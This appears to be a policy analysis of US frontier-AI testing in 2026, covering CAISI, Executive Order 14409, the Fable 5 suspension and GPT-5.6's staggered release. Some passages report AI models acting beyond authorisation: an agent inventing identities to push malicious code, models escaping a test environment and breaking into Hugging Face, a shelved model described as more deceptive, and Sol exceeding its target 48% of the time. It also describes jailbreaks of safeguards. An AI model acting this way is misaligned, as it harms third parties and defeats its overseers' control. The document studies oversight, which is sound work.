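# Centralised government testing of frontier AI models and its effect on time to market and good practice

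## How the United States tests frontier models before release

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most generally capable at the time of its release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests these models under voluntary agreements with their developers, often before release. It mainly tests whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon. This pre-release testing began with agreements made in 2024 and became much larger and more contentious in 2026. CAISI signed agreements with three more developers that May, and in June President Donald Trump issued an executive order that gave a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service.

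Two days after the May agreements, the trade site CIO.com published *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026), which quoted the technology analyst Carmi Levy on their likely effects. Levy said centralised testing and oversight "should streamline the go-to-market process for vendors" and speed the development of best practice, but that "the political overtones of recent government-industry partnerships cannot be ignored." Levy made this forecast while the White House was still reportedly developing the executive order.

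The forecast raises three questions. Does one federal test shorten time to market, meaning the time from when a developer judges a model ready to when it is generally available to customers? Do good methods of testing, safeguarding and releasing models spread among developers because a government centre examines many of their models? Do officials' quarrels and preferences distort the results or the timetable? The answers could easily differ. For example, a federal test might spread excellent methods but delay every developer by a month.

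### Testing, certification and licensing

In testing, evaluators give a model a set of tasks, record how it performs and report the results, but the developer remains free to release it. In certification, a body checks a product against a written standard and confirms that it complies. The law may not require the certificate, but buyers often do. Licensing makes it illegal to sell a product until an authority has approved it, as with new medicines.

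A developer can fit a test into weeks it would have spent on its own checks anyway. A certificate takes time at the start, but the developer may recover that time if customers then drop their own inspections. A licence delays the first sale of a finished product until the authority approves it. Levy's hope of a streamlined path to market would make most sense for certification, but the United States has no certificate for frontier models, and neither CAISI's announcement of its agreements nor the executive order provides for one. The only official label is "covered frontier model", which marks a model whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold, and no vendor would use it in advertising. Even so, Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported a worry that customers will come to prefer models they see as "government-approved".

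On paper, the American system only tests models. In May the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews could shape how and when models reached the public. Officials may be holding back as much for legal reasons as for political ones. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck, who called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress" because existing national-security statutes offer no obvious basis for forcing a company to submit a model.

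That may be right about submission, but the executive has other means of control. In June 2026 it used them to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market and to narrow the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports comments on this from Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Ji described a "soft compliance" system that is voluntary in name but leaves a company no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national-security risk. If Ji is right, the line between testing and licensing depends on what officials do with a worrying result, not on the text of the order.

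### What a government test consists of

A test begins with access. A developer may let evaluators use the model through a service that the company controls, or may put a copy inside a government facility; Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that officials use the word "access" for both. The evaluators often get something different from the product the public will get. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, the measures that stop a released model from helping with harmful tasks, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement of the May agreements. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body.)

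Capability tests use models with their safeguards removed because a model's refusal to attack a server doesn't show whether it could. Evaluators want to know what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what a user could do with a good jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. They give the model hard tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, and record how far it gets.

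Britain's AI Security Institute, which has worked with CAISI since 2024, ran cyber evaluations of this kind on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Nolan reports that the institute deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off key cyber safeguards. Testing a model without these safeguards is more informative but also more dangerous. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the models took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and pressed the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

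To test safeguards, evaluators leave the protections on and try to jailbreak the model in roughly the form customers will use. Capability and safeguard results both matter to a decision about release, because a model that is very good at hacking may be fit to sell if its safeguards are strong, and weak safeguards do little harm if the model's capabilities are limited.

The evaluators then report to the developer, which decides what to change, if anything. Under the 2024 agreements, the government planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on "potential safety improvements to their models"; in 2026 NIST wrote of "driving voluntary product improvements". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Outsiders therefore have little chance of learning what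 a developer changed in response, and will find it hard to trace any particular product improvement to a government test.

### CAISI and its agreements

CAISI started as the US AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI, dropping "safety" from the name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In autumn 2026 the name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though nearly everyone in that year's debate knew it as CAISI.

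The agreements of 5 May 2026 added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI also renegotiated the older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation first. A month earlier, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software.

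CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The centre therefore has some experience of testing, but the total is of little use for judging speed. NIST did not break it down by developer or say how long the evaluations took, and the total appears to include assessments made after release as well as before. Some of the centre's work does not need a developer's permission. For example, it has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download the numbers that make up an open-weight model.

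The May announcement is important for Levy's claim because it records that Lutnick had designated CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing, joint research and the development of best practice. The word "centralise" suggests this kind of arrangement. Even in May, however, several agencies were involved. CAISI convenes a group of government experts called the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members regularly give feedback on evaluations and may join in them. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* lists the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. But a developer could deal with CAISI and let it deal with the other agencies.

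The centre could not easily play that part. By the end of the summer it had no permanent head, as Representative Khanna (2026) complained to Lutnick. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) also sent a letter about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of it is about defending government networks. Section 3 contains the whole testing system and fills less than a page of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

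Trump first told three departments to design a classified benchmark within 60 days: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult the White House's National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Department through NIST. A benchmark is a set of scored tasks that lets evaluators compare models. This one measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so it would not cover a model that is good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking.

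A model whose score passes the threshold is then designated a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Department of War. The list does not include the Commerce Department. The phrase "such a determination" could refer to the threshold or to the decision about a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, and objects that one official then sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

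A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, but it cannot opt out of the determination. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes a post by Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its model scored.

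Under the order, developers that take part let the government use their covered models for as long as 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". A trusted partner is an organisation that gets a covered model before its general release, for instance so that it can patch its own systems before attackers have the same tool. Many reports misplace the 30-day period. Breaking Defense wrote that it came "prior to publication", Nextgov that it came before "wider release", and Gao that it came before public release. The Congressional Research Service, Defense One and the Federation of American Scientists describe the sequence correctly.

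The order could delay a model's public release by weeks more than the 30 days it gives the agencies, or not delay it at all. Suppose a developer gives the government a finished model on 1 September and the agencies use their full 30 days. Trusted partners get it on 1 October. If they have it to themselves for three weeks, the public gets it on 22 October, 51 days after the government did. The order puts no limit on the partners' stage, which can be substantial. Anthropic, for example, shared its preview of Mythos with 150 organisations involved in cyber defence while it held back general release. But the order refers to models "under development", so a developer that hands over a nearly finished model while its own staff are still working on it might lose no time.

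Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get access to such tools where appropriate. The Federation of American Scientists points out that there are no public criteria for choosing partners. The choice matters commercially to a company that sells to banks or utilities, because it determines which customers get the product first.

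Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials cannot use the section to impose one, but they keep their powers under other laws, such as export controls. A later clause, standard in executive orders, provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose review overruns the 30-day limit cannot sue under the order. The limit therefore depends on the agencies' good faith and the developer's willingness to withdraw.

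### The unpublished framework

The order left the practical arrangements to a voluntary framework, due by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The official also had no immediate details on the metrics or on how the government would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters, 2026).

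The next day, the National Cyber Director's office went through the document with representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, but Gao reports that they were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, so the description below comes from people who attended the meeting or heard from those who did.

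Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, gives the fullest description of the framework. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights to itself) that has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national-security risks. Axios' sources said that the document defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk". This definition is hard to reconcile with the order, under which a model's score on a cyber benchmark determines whether it is covered, regardless of whether its weights are open. The framework excludes open models however capable they are at hacking, while "national-security risk" could include risks well beyond hacking. It is not publicly known how the two definitions fit together.

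During the 30-day review, the model sits in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Nolan takes "employees" to include the developer's own staff. If so, the review also restricts frontier developers' use of unreleased models for their own work, a burden that time to market does not measure. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes sense because an early version may behave differently from the one customers get, but it gives up much of the overlap between review and development that the order's wording allowed. A review of a nearly finished model takes up weeks when the developer would otherwise be launching it, and leaves little time to fix any serious problem it finds.

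Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended the loose design the same day at a security conference in Las Vegas. He argued that a formal regulatory regime would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours of completion. He preferred a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which government and companies exchange information and react quickly. This is a fair point, since capabilities shift every few months, but the flexibility also leaves companies uncertain. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that firms outside the briefing would not opt in because they knew too little about the framework.

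According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a 9 September article on incident reporting, participating firms had seen an earlier draft of the framework and sent back changes, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text at the August meeting. Even these firms were therefore working from memory. One source described the official definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, and whether a participating developer could share a model with a foreign government.

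### One federal system, several agencies

The order and CAISI's agreements together spread the work as follows.

| Body | Part in testing |
|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce) | Signs agreements with developers; leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks; helps write guidance |
| NSA (War) | Helps design the classified cyber benchmark; its director designates covered frontier models |
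| Treasury | Helps design the benchmark and framework; runs a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds |
| CISA (Homeland Security) | Helps design the benchmark and framework; advises on designation |
| National Cyber Director (White House) | Advises on design and designation; briefed companies on the framework |
| President's science and technology adviser | Advises on design and designation |
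| NIST (Commerce) | Advises on design of the benchmark and framework |

CAISI appears in the table because of its own agreements; the order does not mention it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, still describes it as industry's primary point of contact, but gives it the lead only in unclassified evaluations. Cybersecurity evaluations can be classified or unclassified, so a developer with a strong hacking model could face one by CAISI under their agreement and a classified one under the order. The May agreements allow testing in classified environments, so the agencies could combine the two, but the order does not require them to or provide for either result to replace the other.

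Gao reported in August that the White House had not made any one department or official responsible for dealing with companies on AI oversight, and that Cairncross, Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were jointly leading the work. Axios' sources also expected officials from various offices to conduct the reviews. Some in Congress object more to which office has the most influence than to how many are involved. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill for civilian-led federal oversight, told reporters that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

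The federal government, rather than the states, tests frontier models in the United States, but it lacks the single office that Levy's forecast needs, where a developer brings a model, answers one set of questions and gets one result. CAISI came close to being that office in May. In late August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference "We want access to all the models", but did not say whether any company had yet supplied an unreleased one. Defense One found nothing in his remarks to establish that the new programme was fully running. Axios reported that in September companies were still unsure how to approach the government or who would review their models.

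## The releases held for government testing in 2026

The government held up two releases in 2026. Both cases fell between Trump's order of 2 June and the completion of the voluntary framework on 3 August, so officials had no agreed procedure to follow. Anthropic had to take a product off the market three days after launching it. OpenAI first offered a new product to about 20 companies, then released it generally 13 days later.

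### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added the strongest safeguards it had ever used. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

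According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours between them attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Anthropic did not break the hours down, so the government's share may have been small.

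In a letter received at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, government officials ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order was an export control, which restricts who may receive sensitive goods or technology. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called it unprecedented and reported that an official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, described it as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. The department did not need Executive Order 14409 to issue the order.

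Officials were worried about a jailbreak but gave no details in the letter, and Anthropic said that day that it had received only verbal evidence. According to Anthropic's later timeline, researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day.

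Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the Amazon findings gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence that the jailbreak itself posed little risk, because a prompt that gets past the safeguards on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. Anthropic says the underlying model is better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. The company reported that the jailbreak had not exposed these advanced abilities, but it had an obvious interest in saying so.

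Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to catch the behaviour in the report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after this change, and Anthropic says they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why the model had to stay off the market for so long. One explanation is that officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, a gap that Anthropic pointed out.

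The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. Commerce lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, described an 18-day standoff, counting only to the day the controls were lifted.

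Along with the new classifier, Anthropic made several promises:

- Government partners would get expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's technical staff on hand during the tests.
- Anthropic would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test its fixes independently.
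- It would set up teams for joint research and give government testers a significant amount of computing power.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic was also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of offensive task it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone else could obtain it. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first two criteria. Officials using such a scale in June might have asked for a fix while Fable 5 stayed on sale.

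The suspension left customers without a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people for 19 days, though Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed available. Cyber defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners at home and abroad. Some of its own employees still could not use its best models in late June, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Customers are still affected after the suspension because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

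None of this lengthened Fable 5's time to market, because the model was already on the market. But a sudden withdrawal can be worse for customers than a delay of the same length, since they may already be building on the product.

Anthropic complied but objected, arguing that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

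### GPT-5.6

According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had meetings at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect to need government approval for each customer or to have the launch limited to around 20 companies.

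The request came from two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI received no directive like Anthropic's. The administration reportedly believed a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got the technology, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

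In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that in its own tests Sol, the most capable of the three versions, had found bugs and building blocks for attacks in the Chromium and Firefox browsers. Sol had not put together a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for assessing dangerous abilities.

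The preview began on 26 June. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the customer list. OpenAI wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that officials saw the names. Axios reported that the government had approved them. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers first had to obtain government clearance, and TechSpot reported that Altman had told staff to expect approval case by case. The government probably did have to approve customers, as OpenAI itself later complained about a "government access process". OpenAI said the process kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders and should not become the long-term default, but accepted it as the best route to a broad release within weeks.

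CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, Axios reported. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. It also widened the preview to customers worldwide in the meantime, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

A White House official denied that the government had approved OpenAI's release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, saying that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model and citing the order's ban on mandatory licensing. This may well be correct as a description of OpenAI's legal duties, since the company acted on a request. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor's product off the market, so it had good reason to treat a request as a condition of release. The official's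 statement also does not fit Anthropic's case, in which the company plainly did not control the timing.

It is hard to tell what CAISI's work changed. OpenAI's launch documents include sections on tests by AISI and by Irregular, a security lab, but the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has no section on CAISI, although the card for the previous model, GPT-5.5, did. The improvements OpenAI describes came from other testers. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU hours, and the best attack it found succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's fixes. Four private organisations began attacking the safeguards on 3 June, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

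The British results were less reassuring, because AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported, and released the model even though AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

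Commerce suspended Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow, yet eight days after Fable's return OpenAI launched Sol, for which universal jailbreaks had repeatedly been found. Officials could defend the difference on the grounds that weak safeguards matter less on a model that is worse at hacking. OpenAI described Sol as competitive on one exploit benchmark with Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had held back in April. Mythos 5 was newer and, by Anthropic's account, better at hacking than any other model. But when given initial access to the network, Sol completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If officials had a common standard for the two decisions, they did not explain it to Anthropic in June.

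The preview also held back the cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, which OpenAI considers less capable of hacking than Sol. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. A company spending $10,000 a day on GPT-5.5 for work that Terra could do equally well would have saved about $65,000 over the 13 days if it had been able to switch on 26 June.

### Releases from August to December

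The framework was a month old when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra was the first model the company rated Critical for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Astra is a closed frontier model with obvious national-security risks, so the framework presumably covers it.

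Yet OpenAI does not mention any US government testing in that overview. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. The omission is weak evidence that CAISI did not test Astra, because CAISI tested GPT-5.6 and that model's card has no section on those tests. OpenAI's agreement with CAISI also makes some testing of Astra likely.

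The dates are also inconclusive. Astra came out 31 days after officials completed the framework, just long enough for a 30-day review. It went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This resembles the order's sequence of government, trusted partners and public, with a very short trusted-partner stage. But OpenAI already had its own programme giving trusted defenders special access, and might have launched Astra this way without the order.

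Three more major models followed. Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October. On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again the public and restricted versions of one underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. All three companies have agreements with CAISI, and Anthropic had promised expanded early access only months before, so government testers probably saw at least some of these models in advance. These facts do not establish how long the testers had the models or whether any launch date changed.

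British testing is easier to follow, though results can be published late. On 1 December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which the designers had planted no way in. Both Astra models solved it with their cyber safeguards turned off. The results came out 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's release and two weeks after the GPT-6.2 card, but AISI may have run the tests much earlier.

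### Delays that developers imposed on themselves

OpenAI itself also slowed GPT-6 Astra's release to add safety testing once it determined that the model might reach the Critical level, Axios reported. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) dates the pause to about a month before launch. OpenAI's concern was close to the government's, and a federal cyber test might have partly overlapped with the company's added testing.

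OpenAI's other delays had different causes. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI described this pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

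The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its users and developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported the decision on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

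A faster federal cyber test would not have sped up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the order's benchmark measures how well a model can hack, whereas OpenAI was worried about what the model might do without being asked. This had become a pressing concern after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. OpenAI reported in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never had. Sol had gone on general sale in July after CAISI's tests.

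### The cases side by side

| Case | Who acted, and how | Dates in 2026 | Length | US government testing | Planned release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Commerce, by export-control directive | Off sale 12 June; back 1 July | 19 days | Before launch; CAISI also tested the old and new safeguards | Already on sale from 9 June |
| Mythos 5 | Commerce, by the same directive | Suspended 12 June; back for about 100 organisations 26 June | 14 days for those organisations | Shares Fable 5's underlying model | Already with partners from 9 June |
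| GPT-5.6 | White House offices, by request | Limited launch 26 June; general release 9 July | 13 days | CAISI, during the preview | No public date |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, under its own safety rules | Slowed about August; limited launch 3 September | Unknown | Likely, but not confirmed | No public date |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, after alignment tests | Shelved by 28 September | Never released | Unknown | October |
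| Gemini 4 Argon | No known hold | Safety account 13 October | None known | Unknown | No public date |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | No known hold | Released 9 November | None known | Unknown | No public date |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No known hold | System card 17 November | None known | Unknown | No public date |
| OpenAI's training pauses | OpenAI | Announced 18 August; 20 September to 1 October | Two weeks; 11 days | Not applicable | Effect on releases unknown |

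The table shows how long each restriction lasted, which may differ from how long government testing delayed the release. That delay depends on when the developer would otherwise have released the model, which is unclear for GPT-5.6. If OpenAI would have launched it to everyone on 26 June, the delay was 13 days. If OpenAI would have run its own one-week preview first, government testing added six days. OpenAI gave its own reasons for a phased release, including the limits of its benchmarks, and its private testers were still working in early July. But the month of previews with officials may already have postponed the limited launch, in which case the total delay was longer than 13 days.

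GPT-6.1 Astra is the only case in the table with a planned launch month, October. If GPT-6.2 Astra was its replacement and came out on the date of its system card, customers got it 17 to 47 days after the planned launch, depending on the intended day. This delay was self-imposed, and at 47 days it would be more than twice as long as Fable 5's suspension.

Testing may still have delayed the autumn releases that had no known hold. A developer that expects a 30-day review can build it into the schedule before announcing anything, and then launch on time. Outsiders can't distinguish this from a review that overlapped with the developer's own testing and added no delay.

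## The case that one federal test speeds release and spreads good practice

Levy did not explain why centralised testing would bring models to market sooner. In *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* he also warned that the industry could not let vendors "make up the rules as they go along", but this supports common rules rather than faster release. Officials, legislators and developers have since given better reasons, though they rarely explain each step of the argument. One federal test might save time before launch, make the product easier to sell afterwards, or improve the testing itself, and each of these benefits needs separate evidence.

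### How one test could save time

NIST announced in May that the Commerce Department had made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact", which offered developers a way to deal with the government once. A developer that deals with five offices separately has to agree access and confidentiality terms with each, give each secure access to the model, and answer much the same questions five times. It then has to wait for the slowest office before it can launch. If CAISI acts for all five, it can gather their questions, run one set of tests and share the results.

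Developers deal with many government offices. Anthropic said in its statement of 30 June that over the previous ten weeks it had worked with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices for cyber policy and science, and several national-security agencies. Those talks were about the approach behind the executive order, not the testing of one model, but most of the same offices have a part in testing.

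The House sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also want a single set of rules to replace those of the states. Representative Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said it would give the largest developers "a single, clear national standard to build on" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). When Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead Republican sponsor, released an earlier draft in June, their colleague Erin Houchin warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would leave America behind China (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

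Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, similarly argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a patchwork of state laws diverts developers' resources from safety work, especially at small companies. But Lehane describes the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws as published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, none of which makes a developer wait for a government test before launch. Replacing the state laws with a federal one would therefore save legal and administrative work but might barely shorten time to market.

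A test that developers know in advance could save more time, because they could prepare for it during training:

1. The government publishes what it will measure and what results would worry it.
2. The developer runs its own version of the test on the partly trained model and sees how dangerous the model is becoming.
3. It builds safeguards to match, and its own staff and contractors attack them while training continues.
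4. The government's test at the end mostly confirms what the developer already knows.

Suppose a 30-day review finds a weakness on its last day, and the developer needs two weeks to fix it, about as long as Anthropic and the government spent on Fable 5's new classifier. The launch slips to day 44, or later if officials want to test the fix. If the developer had known the test in advance, it could have found and fixed the weakness during training and launched on day 30.

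In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. A published standard might have let the company start this work earlier, and would have specified how strong the safeguards had to be.

The government can publish the abilities it is worried about without publishing the test questions. Devin Lynch, a former official in the National Cyber Director's office, wanted CAISI to "define, and publish, what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with", according to Cybersecurity Dive. A developer that knows its model will be tested on taking over a company network unaided can prepare without seeing the network the evaluators will use. The questions themselves should stay secret, since a developer could otherwise train its model or its safeguards to handle those questions and little else.

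Clear rules could also exempt some models from testing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law dated the same day as Trump's executive order, proposes thresholds for when a new version of a tested model needs another evaluation. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in under five months. At that pace, a 30-day review of every update would take up much of the year, and exempting minor updates could save more time than any improvement in the test.

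### How a passed test could help sales

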